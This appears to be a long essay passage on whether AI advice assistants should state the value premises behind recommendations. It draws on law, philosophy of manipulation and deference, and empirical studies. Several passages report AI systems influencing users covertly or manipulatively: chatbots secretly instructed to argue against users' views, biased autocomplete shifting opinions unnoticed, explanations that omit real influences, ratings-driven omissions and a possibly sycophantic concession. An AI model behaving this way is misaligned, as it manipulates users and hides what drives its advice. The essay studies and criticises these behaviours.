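The analogy with an AI assistant also fails in other ways. Kagan stressed that investors expect more care from a formal filing than from people's offhand judgments in daily life. A chatbot conversation is informal, and the user can ask follow-up questions, which a reader of a registration statement can't easily do.

The two cases also differ in who has the relevant information. Omnicare knew what its lawyers had told it and investors didn't, but in the mortgage case the homeowner has better information than the assistant about whether the job is secure. A company can also check its records to see whether it consulted a lawyer, while a model's account of how it reached its answer may be wrong.

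The court also asked what a *reasonable* investor would infer, so its test doesn't protect someone with unusual values. (The legal test of material risk in medicine can take account of what matters to a particular patient.) The omitted facts it considered were about what the company had investigated and what it knew. Omnicare therefore most strongly supports disclosing weak evidence or a skipped check, such as not looking up a fund's charges before recommending it. It gives less support for stating value premises, although these are among the premises the honesty argument fits best.

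### Whether openness can mislead

The argument from honesty assumes that hearing the premise will make people's beliefs more accurate. In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), John used climate science to argue that openness can make beliefs less accurate. John concluded that scientists have no basic obligation to be sincere, open, honest or transparent.

Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, sets out John's reasoning. On this account, people who learn from scientists accept both that scientific institutions work well enough for scientists' claims to meet scientific standards and that claims meeting those standards deserve belief. Most climate sceptics accept these standards but doubt that climate scientists follow them.

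Many people judge whether science is working by an idealised picture of it. *Epistemic Trust in Scientific Experts* explains that they may, for example, expect certainty and so take the revision of an earlier result as a sign of bad science. People with an interest in spreading doubt can exploit such misunderstandings.

John's main example is "Climategate". In 2009, private emails between climate scientists became public, including one about using a "trick" to "hide the decline". Moore (2018) writes in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust* that the emails looked damaging to outsiders but showed nothing like fraud. Readers had learned more about how the scientists worked, and many drew the wrong conclusion.

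Openness might eventually give people a more realistic view of science, but John thinks the damage in the meantime could be serious. Experts may therefore do better to "well-lead" people, which means leading them to true beliefs by hiding complications or sounding more precise than the evidence allows. In one of John's examples, a shepherd sees a single wolf attacking the sheep but shouts that it is a pack, so that the villagers will come running.

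A similar problem could arise with financial advice. A homeowner who thinks competent advisers don't need assumptions might hear "This assumes shares return 5% a year" as an admission of guesswork and reject a sensible recommendation. The statement would be true, but it would leave the homeowner with a false belief about the quality of the advice.

Moore replies that well-leading fails if the experts admit to it. An assistant couldn't expect users to trust it as before if it announced that it hides some premises for their own good. The method also depends on people already trusting the experts, so it doesn't help where trust is low, and it can make matters worse if people find out. Moore compares John's position to that of American doctors in 1961, when 90% of those surveyed said they would choose not to tell patients they had cancer.

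Figdor adds that John's position is inconsistent. John condemns wishful speaking because it treats people's beliefs merely as a means to another end. But the shepherd does the same by exaggerating to get the villagers to act. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, also rejects John's view, calling it a form of paternalism about what people should know.

These replies show that deceiving people for their own good is hard to defend, but they don't remove the risk of misunderstanding. *Lying increases trust in science* reports that openness raises trust when the news is good and lowers it when the news is bad. It recommends correcting the public's idealised view of science, which would take time.

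Moore suggests that other people can help with the interpretation. To judge experts, most people rely on journalists, politicians or campaign groups that have looked more closely. During the AIDS crisis, for example, the activist group ACT UP learned enough about medical research to scrutinise it on behalf of the people affected. Consumer groups could similarly check the premises behind an AI assistant's advice across many cases.

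Scrutiny of reasons can also backfire. Moore describes the economist Andrea Prat's argument that clients who ask fund managers to explain their strategy may get worse results than clients who look only at returns, because the managers start doing what the clients consider appropriate instead of what they think will work best. If users rated assistants on their stated premises, developers might likewise produce assistants that give agreeable premises and worse advice.

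John's worry is strongest when people need expertise to interpret what they hear. Most homeowners can't tell whether a 5% forecast is reasonable, so the assistant may have to explain that every recommendation of this kind needs a forecast. But they can understand "This assumes your job is secure" or "This assumes you can live with a loss" without such help.

### Whether stating values costs trust

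*Values in environmental research* (Elliott, McCright and colleagues, 2017) reports two online experiments on what happens when scientists say which values they hold. US adults, 494 in the first experiment and 482 in the second, read a slide from a talk by a fictional scientist, Dr. Riley Spence, about bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in plastics whose health risks scientists dispute. Spence either mentioned no values, favoured economic growth, or favoured public health. Spence gave a view on whether BPA causes harm in the first experiment and recommended more or less regulation in the second.

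Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they trusted Spence to do things such as report all sides of the research fairly. The table shows the average difference from the ratings of a scientist who mentioned no values.

| Value Spence stated | When assessing the evidence | When recommending a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | −0.89 | −1.05 |
| Public health | −0.46 | −0.27 (not statistically significant) |

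Trust fell most among participants who put public health first. When Spence favoured growth and recommended less regulation, they rated their trust 1.96 points lower than when Spence made the same recommendation without mentioning values. No group trusted Spence significantly more for stating a value, but when Spence recommended a policy, participants who shared the stated value didn't trust Spence significantly less either. The experiment in which Spence recommended a policy is the closer comparison for an assistant, which also recommends what to do.

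Elliott and colleagues call their results exploratory. Their participants were younger and more liberal than the US public, some of the groups they compared had fewer than 100 people, and both experiments concerned a single chemical. Hicks and Lobato repeated the research in 2022 and did not find that scientists lost credibility by stating their values, even when participants held different ones. The evidence that stating values reduces trust is therefore mixed.

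In later experiments, people rated academics as less credible if they showed party loyalties. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, asked 1,700 US respondents to rate invented academics whose profiles included political posts based on real tweets. Respondents rated strong Republicans 39% less credible than politically neutral academics, and strong Democrats 11% less. The figures were 9% for moderate Republicans and 7% for moderate Democrats. The researchers found the same pattern in a second sample of 2,000 people.

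A party label suggests many opinions, most of them irrelevant to the research, so these penalties are probably a poor guide to the effect of naming one premise. Alabrese and colleagues also cite a 2017 study by Kotcher and colleagues in which climate scientists lost little credibility by advocating policies, except when they supported nuclear power. The kind of value may matter too. *Value-Based Narratives Foster Trust in Scientists and Communication Behaviors* (2025) found that people identified more with a scientist they saw as benevolent, and advises scientists to share their altruistic motives.

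Lower trust is not always a bad result. A participant who put health first had reason to be wary of a policy recommendation from someone who put growth first, because the recommendation may have depended on a value premise the participant rejected. The honesty argument for naming such premises is that people can then object to them.

In the first experiment, when Spence assessed the evidence and reached the conclusion that the stated value would suggest, trust fell even among participants who shared that value. This result is harder to defend. These participants may have assumed that a scientist with any stated values must be biased, which is the kind of misunderstanding John describes.

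An assistant can avoid some of this suspicion by stating the premise as a condition about the user, such as "This makes sense if you can live with a loss," rather than as its own preference, such as "I value growth over safety." The user can then correct the condition if it is wrong. None of these experiments tested a conditional recommendation, so the size of any effect on trust is unknown.

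## Manipulation through what is taken for granted

Advice can be manipulative even when the homeowner believes nothing false, because manipulation concerns how the advice influences a decision, whereas the argument from honesty concerns false beliefs. For example, an assistant might get the homeowner to invest by dwelling on how foolish they would feel if share prices rose and they had not invested. Philosophers disagree about what makes this kind of influence manipulative, and their accounts differ on whether an assistant manipulates someone when it unintentionally leaves a value premise unstated.

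### Three accounts of manipulation

One account equates manipulation with hidden influence. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* quotes their explanation that influence is covert when the person is unaware of it and "couldn't easily become aware of" it by trying to work out what was affecting them.

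By this standard, an unstated premise often isn't hidden. The homeowner can ask "Why invest?", and the assistant may answer that it gave little weight to certainty. But models' explanations can leave out influences on their answers, as with the loan decisions that varied with an applicant's religion. If the homeowner asks and the answer leaves out an influence, that influence is hidden in the full sense. Even then, an accidental omission doesn't target anyone's weaknesses, so it doesn't meet the whole definition.

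Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) defines manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals: beliefs should be true, desires should follow the person's reasons, and emotions should suit the situation. The attempt doesn't have to be secret. The influencer's own view of the ideals is the standard, so a person who passes on a bad argument in good faith isn't manipulating anyone. An accidental omission isn't manipulative either, because it isn't an attempt. More surprisingly, the account also implies that a company isn't being manipulative if it trains its assistant to play down certainty because it sincerely thinks people worry too much about losses.

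Klenk argues that manipulation can be entirely open. In an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice plans a trip to New York, and her father Mike keeps telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear". Janice feels so guilty that she cancels. Mike hides nothing, yet the pressure seems manipulative. The example also poses a problem for Noggle's view, because Mike believes Janice ought to feel guilty.

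Klenk proposes instead that manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator wants a certain result and does not care whether the method shows the other person a reason for it. Mike uses guilt because it will keep Janice at home, whether or not she learns anything from it about the dangers of New York.

This account is the easiest to apply to a program, because it doesn't require an intention to hide or mislead. It does require an aim, which for an assistant might be the goal its developer trained it to achieve. Suppose a company trains its assistant to get high ratings, and users prefer answers that don't mention certainty. The assistant then leaves certainty out because this pleases people, whether or not it helps them see their reasons. On Klenk's account, that could be manipulation even if nobody at the company chose the omission.

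The table applies the three accounts to four ways an assistant might get the homeowner to invest.

| What the assistant does | Hidden influence | Falling short of ideals | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out certainty by mistake, although its developer trained it to give relevant reasons | No | No | No |
| Leaves out certainty because users rated such answers more highly | Only if manipulation can be unintentional | No | Yes |
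| Conceals the premise on the orders of a company that sells the fund and expects the homeowner to object | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Openly plays on the fear of missing out because it works | No | Yes, if the company thinks the fear is excessive | Yes |

The homeowner could receive the same sentence in the first three cases. They can't tell from the advice alone whether it is manipulative, because that depends on why the assistant produced it. An unstated premise is therefore weak evidence of manipulation. An accusation of manipulation better fits a company that knows its training rewards such omissions and does nothing about them.

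### Presupposition

An answer can also contain a premise without stating it. Someone who writes "The problem with overpaying is that you miss out on growth" claims that overpaying means missing out on growth, but takes for granted, or *presupposes*, that there is a problem with overpaying. Linguists test for a presupposition by denying the sentence or turning it into a question. "The problem with overpaying isn't that you miss out on growth" and "Is the problem with overpaying that you miss out on growth?" both still imply that overpaying has a problem.

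This makes a presupposition harder to reject than an ordinary claim. If the homeowner replies "No, that's not true", they seem to be disputing the point about growth. To challenge the presupposition, they have to interrupt the conversation and ask, "Wait, why is it a problem?"

When a speaker says something that makes sense only on a further assumption, listeners tend to treat that assumption as settled. The philosopher David Lewis called this *accommodation* in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979). If a colleague says "My sister is picking me up", nobody asks for proof that the sister exists. Accommodation saves time, but listeners can accept value premises in the same way. A homeowner may discuss how to solve "the problem with overpaying" without having decided that overpaying is a problem.

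Unstated premises don't always take this form. The premise that certainty matters little is part of the justification for "Put the £300 into shares", but the sentence neither states it nor presupposes it in the linguist's sense. Checking an answer for loaded language would catch "the problem with overpaying" but miss the premise behind a plain instruction to invest.

Loaded words are common in advice on public policy. A post from the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, records a conversation about health insurance regulation in which Claude called a stricter rule on mental health cover a "value-add". Speaking of a rule's "main value-add" presupposes that the rule adds value, whatever the rest of the sentence claims. The writer objected that the rule also raises premiums for people who don't want the cover.

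Claude conceded that the phrase was "entirely mine" and said the rule extends existing obligations to insurance for small groups, which is a gain for some people and a compelled purchase for others. It added that most writing on insurance uses the vocabulary of those who benefit, calling mandates "protections" and their absence a "gap".

Claude's concession is weak evidence about why it used the phrase. The writer had already accused it of bias, and a sycophantic model might have agreed with the opposite accusation too. Claude's explanation is plausible but may not give the real reason. Whatever the reason, the phrase is loaded, and part of the replacement is too, since "compelled purchase" is how an opponent of the rule would describe it. Someone who sees insurance as a way to share risks might object to "compelled purchase" as strongly as the writer objected to "value-add".

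### Experiments on presupposed claims

The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus showed in 1975 that a presupposition can alter what people think they remember. She had 150 students watch a short film of a car journey, then asked half of them how fast the car was going "when it passed the barn". The film had no barn in it. A week later, 17.3% of the students who had been asked this said they had seen a barn, compared with 2.7% of those who had answered a question that didn't mention one.

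Another experiment in the same paper, *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, compared presupposing an object with asking about it directly, as in "Did you see a barn?" A week later, students reported seeing objects that were not in the film 29.2% of the time after questions that presupposed them, 15.6% after direct questions, and 8.4% after neither. A direct question invites people to check their memory, which may explain part of the difference.

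Thoma, Becker and Kißler compared presuppositions with assertions in 2023 and concluded that a presupposition persuades more than an assertion if the listener takes it as given. A homeowner who has never thought about the value of certainty may accept the phrase "the problem with overpaying" without noticing that it presupposes a problem, but one who hates debt is likely to question it.

People hold speakers responsible for what they presuppose. Mazzarella and colleagues (2018) found that when a message turned out to be false, participants were more willing to trust a speaker who had only implied the falsehood than one who had asserted or presupposed it. An assistant's developer therefore can't expect users to excuse a false premise just because the assistant never stated it as a claim. But users have to discover that a premise is false before they can blame anyone for it, and they can't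 check a value premise by observation.

Stating a presupposition openly removes much of its advantage. An assistant that says "I'm counting slower growth as a drawback. Is it one for you?" makes the same judgment as one that says "the problem with overpaying", but the homeowner can just answer no.

### How much AI influences opinions

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence that people can miss a slant in AI-written text. The researchers asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and the others received suggestions from GPT-3, an older model, instructed to favour one side.

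Afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant moved opinions by a similar amount in the other direction. Only 30% of people whose views the assistant opposed, and 10% of those whose views it supported, noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced. The researchers gave the model its opinion deliberately, but warn that a model could also be "opinionated by accident".

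*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a larger study that several of the same researchers published in Science Advances in March 2026. In the first of two experiments, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Those who received biased suggestions moved nearly half a point towards the AI's position on a five-point scale, and even the 30% or so who accepted none of the suggestions shifted. Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing and was influenced less, which supports the idea that influence is stronger when it doesn't look like an argument. However, people who write with an assistant also spend longer with its arguments and partly make them their own, so the difference may have little to do with concealment.

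*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a very different result in everyday use. The researchers built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people, who used it for four weeks before the main experiment. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot followed a secret instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, raising the subject only when a conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

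Eight weeks of covert argument changed support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which could have been chance, while one open conversation changed it by 21 points. On a measure that combined three questions, the covert effect was statistically significant but only about a tenth as large as the open one.

This is a serious problem for the view that hidden influence is stronger than open influence, but the two groups received very different amounts of persuasion. The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention. When the subject did come up, the chatbot spent a median of 54 words per conversation on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The researchers also measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, when the arguments were fresh.

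The difference in exposure can't explain the whole gap. When Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on people the covert arguments had reached, it roughly doubled but was still less than a fifth of the effect of open arguments. Users whose earlier conversations had offered more openings for such arguments encountered more than twice as many as those with the fewest openings, but were no more persuaded.

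A smaller experiment within the study is closer to the homeowner's situation. In the third week, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed either to present it favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. The initial shift was about five times the effect of covert persuasion on basic income, which was weak partly because the subject rarely came up. Someone who asks an assistant what to do with £300 a month has raised the subject themselves, so any slant in the answer is sure to reach them.

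An unintended slant may influence people less than a deliberate one. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which voters discussed a policy with a model. Models instructed to argue for one side moved opinions by more than 10 percentage points relative to models without such instructions. The models without instructions had no detectable effect, even though many of them leaned to one side when answering political surveys. This is the best evidence that unintended premises do little to change people's political opinions.

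But advice can change what people do without changing their opinions. A homeowner may act on someone else's weighting by following the recommendation to invest, yet still value certainty as much as before. None of these experiments would detect this, because they measured what people thought about an issue, not whether their choices matched their own values.

The strength of an influence also doesn't settle whether it is wrong. Susser and colleagues consider loss of autonomy the main harm of manipulation, and a person can lose some control over a decision even if hidden influence rarely succeeds. The results do change the practical advice, because if open argument is so effective, an assistant that names its premises and then argues for them may influence people far more than one that leaves them unstated.

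Two other findings add to this concern. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters, mainly because it could supply more information more quickly. In the experiments described in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), everyone talked to an AI, but some people believed they were talking to a human. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were more persuaded, apparently because they saw little point in trying to change its mind. A homeowner who hears three paragraphs on why certainty is overrated has learned the premise, but may find it harder to reject than one who hears "This assumes you can live with a loss."

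### Warnings and disclosed nudges

Naming a premise is meant to help people resist advice that doesn't suit them. Research on warnings is mixed on whether telling people about an influence helps them resist it. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk to a model that was trying to change their political views. Some first read a short warning that models can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in opinion by about half. In one of the study's two experiments, some people were also told which side the model would argue for, but this had no significant effect beyond that of the general warning.

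In the second experiment of the Science Advances study, 1,097 people used a biased assistant to write about subjects such as the death penalty. The researchers told some of them about the bias beforehand and others straight afterwards, but Dolan reports that neither reduced the shift in opinion. People may find it easier to resist an argument that a chatbot makes to them than one that they are helping to write.

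The content of a warning matters too. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*, reports that the label did not change how persuasive the messages were. But in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), hints that ChatGPT favoured the other political party reduced the correction of mistaken beliefs by 28%. The people who resisted correction ended up less accurate, so a warning can make people more suspicious without making them better at judging which claims to reject.

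Research on nudges points to a similar limit. A *nudge* is a way of presenting options that influences people's choices without removing any option, such as a box that is already ticked. An assistant's recommendation resembles a nudge, since the homeowner can ignore it but may go along with whatever it suggests. Critics often say that nudges work only when people are unaware of them, and researchers have tested this by telling people about the nudge.

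In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to complete hypothetical instructions for their end-of-life care, on a form that preselected either prolonging life or putting comfort first. The preselected answer still influenced people's choices when the researchers told them about it. Bruns and colleagues (2018) found much the same with a preset contribution to climate protection. Participants who learned that the preset amount might influence them, or why the researchers had chosen it, didn't contribute significantly less.

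When a nudge still works after people are told about it, it is harder to argue that it depends on secrecy. But the result also gives less reason to hope that disclosure will restore people's control. Participants may have been happy with the preselected answer, or they may have known about the influence but been unable to correct for it. The experiments don't fully separate these explanations.

Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016) found in experiments that disclosing the purpose of a preset option made it seem fairer but did little to weaken its effect. Prompting people to spell out their own preferences weakened the effect more. Telling the homeowner "I lean towards investing" is like disclosing the option's purpose, because it gives them nothing to check. "This assumes you can live with a loss" is closer to the prompt, because the homeowner has to consult their own preferences to know whether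 it is true.

### Choosing which premises to name

An assistant can also steer people by choosing which premises to name. Suppose it adds "This assumes interest rates stay high" whenever it recommends paying off the mortgage, but adds nothing when it recommends investing. Every statement is true, but the caveat casts doubt on paying off the mortgage, while the premise behind investing seems settled because it is never mentioned.

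This can happen without a plan. The covert chatbots in the basic income experiment had instructions to persuade. Velez and colleagues report that the chatbots often acknowledged basic income's benefits before arguing against it, but often mentioned no trade-offs when arguing for it.

The usual reply is that an assistant also steers people when it names no premises, because its advice still relies on them. Defenders of nudging make the same point about cafeterias, which have to put some food first. The reply shows that staying silent doesn't make advice neutral, but it doesn't justify any particular choice of which premises to name, just as a cafeteria can still be wrong to put its most profitable cake first.

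A better reply is that outsiders can check which premises an assistant names. If reversing the premise about certainty changes the advice and reversing the one about interest rates doesn't, an assistant that mentions only interest rates has named the wrong premise. Testers can run this comparison for both options and see whether the assistant attaches more caveats to one of them. Velez and colleagues likewise argue that covert persuasion must show up in what a chatbot writes, so independent audits could detect it. However, omissions are harder to spot than political asides, and testers must judge for themselves which disputes are genuine.

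The user can also check the assistant, since they can dispute a premise it states, and seeing one may prompt them to ask about others. Klenk's account suggests that the assistant should name the premises most likely to change this homeowner's mind, in either direction, because doing so shows them the reasons that bear on their decision. If it instead picks whichever premises make investing look best, the list can be manipulative even when every statement in it is true.

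## Deference and when advice may be followed without its reasons

Deference is often sensible. Few patients who take an antibiotic could say why the doctor chose that one. Yet the arguments from honesty and manipulation both rest on the assumption that people are better off seeing what their advice depends on. If the homeowner can sensibly take an assistant's word that investing is the better choice, an unstated premise may do no harm, and stopping to judge it may even lead to a worse decision.

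### When weighing the reasons makes you do worse

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz asked what could justify subjecting your will to someone else's. His answer, revised in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), is that an authority can serve the people it directs. His main condition is that you conform better to the reasons that already apply to you if you intend to be guided by the authority than if you don't. The authority's instruction then replaces your own assessment of those reasons. Raz calls this *pre-emption*. If the authority has already taken a consideration into account, adding it again yourself counts it twice.

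*Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski 2014) applies this idea to belief and argues that even people who value autonomy can be justified in believing something on authority. On this view, learning what a better-placed person believes gives you a reason that replaces your own reasons on the matter.

Some invented numbers show why overruling a better adviser is costly. Suppose an adviser gets 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right, you get 70 right, and your mistakes are unrelated to the adviser's. On average:

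- You and the adviser agree on 66 questions and disagree on 34.
- Where you disagree, the adviser is right 27 times and you are right 7 times.
- If you always follow the adviser, you get 90 right.
- If you overrule the adviser in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, you get 80 right.

Overruling the adviser helps only if you are right more than half the time when you do it. If you did it ten times, those ten would have to include at least six of the seven questions on which you know better. Feeling sure may not be enough, because you may feel just as sure about some of the other 27.

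Jäger (2016), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, objects that pre-emption gives odd results when you and the authority already agree, since you would have to replace good reasons of your own. On a rival view, an expert's opinion is one strong piece of evidence among others. In the example, both views lead to the same policy, because someone who weighed the evidence properly would side with an adviser who is right in 79% of disagreements.

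The numbers also hold only if you know nothing relevant that the adviser doesn't. A homeowner who has heard that their department is closing should not follow advice that assumes a steady salary, however good the assistant is at forecasting. If the assistant says "This assumes your job is secure", the homeowner can check that against what they already know, without being invited to second-guess the forecast for shares.

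### Why moral questions seem different

Suppose you are wondering whether it is acceptable to eat meat. Hills points out in *Moral Testimony* (2013) that nobody objects if you take a friend's word on whether animals can suffer. It seems odder to take the friend's word that eating them is wrong and think no more about it. Sarah McGrath calls this oddity a "datum" in *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009). The deference is "pure" when the friend gives no reasons.

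This is puzzling because the friend may be right, and refusing to learn something true looks irrational. Hills answers that we want *moral understanding* as well as moral knowledge. You understand why something is wrong if you can follow an explanation, put it in your own words, reason from the explanation to the conclusion and back, and do the same in similar cases. These abilities take practice, so a friend can't pass them on in a sentence. Hills also argues that a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone said it was right does the right thing but isn't responding to what makes it right.

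This doesn't make moral deference always wrong. Hills discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. Jones thinks Peter should believe the women who point it out, even when he can't see their reasons. Hills accepts that people with poor judgment may do better to follow someone else. Howell (2014), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, allows that it might almost always be right to defer when learning a moral fact another way would be burdensome, even though reaching it without deferring would have been better.

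In *Moral Deference*, David Enoch defends deference more strongly, arguing that people ought to minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, and that this sometimes requires them to defer. Knutzen's *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency* retells Enoch's main example. When fighting breaks out in the Middle East, Enoch, an Israeli, gets swept up in nationalist feeling and later regrets it, while his colleague Alon reaches the sober view much sooner. If Enoch has to vote during the next conflict, it seems reckless to ignore Alon.

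Knutzen accepts this example but thinks there is still a presumption against moral deference. Other reasons can outweigh it, most clearly when someone has to act, the stakes are high, and another person is better placed to judge. Knutzen also argues that keeping a moral belief on someone's word is generally worse than forming it that way. Nobody would mind if you believed a fact about arctic foxes for 20 years because a friend told you, but it would be disappointing if, after all that time, the friend's word was still your only reason for thinking it wrong to hunt them to extinction. By this reasoning, asking an assistant for one urgent moral verdict is less worrying than relying on its verdicts for years without thinking them through.

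### Whether this holds for personal values

How much the homeowner minds losing money isn't usually a moral question, so Hills's account of grasping moral reasons doesn't apply directly. But the unease about deference extends beyond morality, as Enoch also observes. Knutzen suggests that people should normally decide for themselves on questions such as whether to have chemotherapy, whom to marry, and how to spend a free afternoon, even if someone else could judge them better.

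Another, simpler objection to deferring on personal values is that the adviser is usually less reliable about them than the person being advised. Davia and Palmira (2015) argue in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* that moral deference seems suspicious because it resembles deferring to a peer, someone no better placed than you are. An assistant that has read two lines from the homeowner isn't even a peer on what the homeowner cares about. It may meet Raz's main condition on share returns, but it doesn't meet it on how much certainty is worth to the homeowner.

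Ignoring this difference can make advice much worse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an assistant's forecasts are right 90% of the time, and that the weight it gives to certainty suits 60% of homeowners. If the two are unrelated, both premises are right in 54% of cases. If the assistant states the value premise and homeowners' corrections make it right 95% of the time, both premises are right in about 86% of cases, even though the homeowners still take the forecast entirely on trust.

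People can be wrong about their own values. A homeowner who claims to be relaxed about risk may have sold all their investments in the last crash, and their partner may remember it better than they do. But the homeowner can consider that evidence once somebody mentions it, and it doesn't justify assuming they have a typical borrower's priorities.

Some choices may have no correct answer for an expert to know. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) uses the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea of a "hard choice", where neither option is better overall and the person has to make one worth choosing by deciding on it. Someone choosing between careers in law and botany may face such a choice, in which case an adviser could describe both lives accurately and still be unable to say which is better.

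A homeowner can therefore defer to the assistant on the facts and still need to hear the value premise. Disputed forecasts fall between facts and values. If experts disagree about future share returns, the assistant may predict them little better than the homeowner can, so the homeowner needs to know about the dispute to decide how far to defer.

### "Just tell me what to do"

A homeowner who types "Just tell me what to do" may still care about the premises behind the advice. They may want to skip the arithmetic, or they may be tired of answers that list considerations on both sides. They are handing over the value judgment only if they want someone else to make the choice, as some patients do with a doctor.

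People can reasonably let an assistant make a value judgment for them if they know the choice involves one. Someone who hardly cares which option they take, or who gets miserable thinking about money, can say "pick one". But a homeowner who thinks the question has a correct answer, like a sum, hasn't agreed to use the assistant's view of how much certainty is worth.

The assistant can give the homeowner a recommendation and still make its value premise clear: "Invest it, as long as your job is secure and you could live with a loss. If you couldn't, pay down the mortgage." The recommendation comes first, and the homeowner is free to ignore the rest. Replying only that the answer depends on their values would be refusing the request. If they answer the recommendation with "I don't mind, you choose", they have knowingly handed over the choice, and the assistant doesn't need to repeat the premise.

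One objection is that people sometimes delegate to avoid responsibility. Someone who would blame themselves for a bad investment may be relieved to be told what to do, and even one sentence about living with a loss gives some of the responsibility back to them. This is a real drawback, but it is much less serious than the homeowner putting £300 a month for years into something they can't bear to own.

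Even if the homeowner fully consents to letting the assistant decide how much certainty matters, the assistant still doesn't know whether their job is secure. Their consent to let it choose where this month's £300 goes also doesn't extend to deciding whether to sell the house.

### Whether the decision is still yours

Deferring on values may have a drawback even when the advice turns out well. *Owning Decisions* (Zeiser, 2024) describes Susan, a recruiter who cares about diversity, team spirit and specialist skills and is wary of workaholics. To save time, she uses an AI tool that ranks applicants, but she doesn't know exactly how it weighs experience against education or other skills.

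Zeiser distinguishes three kinds of responsibility. *Accountability* concerns who deserves blame or praise, *answerability* concerns who can explain and justify a decision, and *attributability* concerns whose values it expresses. Susan may be accountable for hiring the candidate the tool ranked first, because she had the final say. But if the ranking depended on priorities she never endorsed, the decision is less hers than if she had understood and accepted them. Zeiser calls this an "attributability-gap".

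Zeiser argues that the gap remains even if the tool's priorities match Susan's, because she didn't know what the tool's priorities were. This is the least convincing part of the argument. A homeowner who would have chosen to invest anyway seems to lose little by not knowing how the assistant weighed certainty. They may, however, find it harder to justify the decision if share prices fall and their partner asks why they didn't pay off the mortgage, because "the assistant told me to" is a poor explanation.

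Zeiser discusses three remedies. Users could learn what a tool's values are and endorse them, they could adjust the tool to match their own values, or the tool could supply information and leave the value judgments to them. Naming contested premises is a way to achieve the first. But a system's values may be hard to state if it learned them from other people's choices. Zeiser's example is software that recommends breast cancer treatments by predicting what doctors would decide. It turns many doctors' value judgments into a probability without showing what they thought justified the treatment.

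Ownership is a matter of degree, and Zeiser leaves open when a gap is harmful. Everyone relies on the judgments of scientists and witnesses, and few people need to feel that a choice of battery expresses who they are. Someone who knowingly tells an assistant to choose also leaves a gap, since the priorities behind the choice still aren't theirs. But they decided to delegate and can explain why.

Philosophers have debated similar problems for AI ethics assistants, programs that would help people make moral decisions. Lang contrasts generic advisers, which apply a fixed set of values, with personalised ones, which work from the user's own. Users of a generic adviser such as the Catholic chatbot Father Justin can easily guess its main value premises, but Lang doubts that anyone has reason to choose such an adviser unless they already share at least some of its values.

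A personalised adviser has to decide which of a person's values to use, because people change and don't always live up to their ideals. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem. Suppose a user who has resolved to give up meat asks whether to eat the meat a generous host has served them. The adviser could hold them to the resolution or accept that their priorities have changed. Lang thinks it should discuss the conflict with the user, an approach called "co-reasoning". With the homeowner, it might say, "Last year you told me that debt kept you awake. Is that still true?"

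Better personalisation would make an assistant's guesses about a user more accurate, but the assistant would still need to state them. An assistant that silently assumed a user was still worried about debt, as they were last year, could recommend paying off the mortgage even though the user no longer had that worry.

Other philosophers have proposed a "Socratic" assistant, which would improve people's reasoning without promoting particular values. Lang doubts that it could be completely neutral about values, because something has to determine which questions and objections it raises. An assistant that asked the homeowner only about market crashes, for instance, would be encouraging them to pay off the mortgage.

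### How people rely on AI advice

Deference works well only if people follow good advice and question bad advice. The evidence on whether explanations help them do this is discouraging. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 US adults difficult factual questions and showed them answers, half of them wrong, from a fictional model called Theta. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

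| What came with Theta's answer | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, although people opened a link only about a quarter of the time. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the protection against wrong answers. (People agreed with so many wrong answers partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

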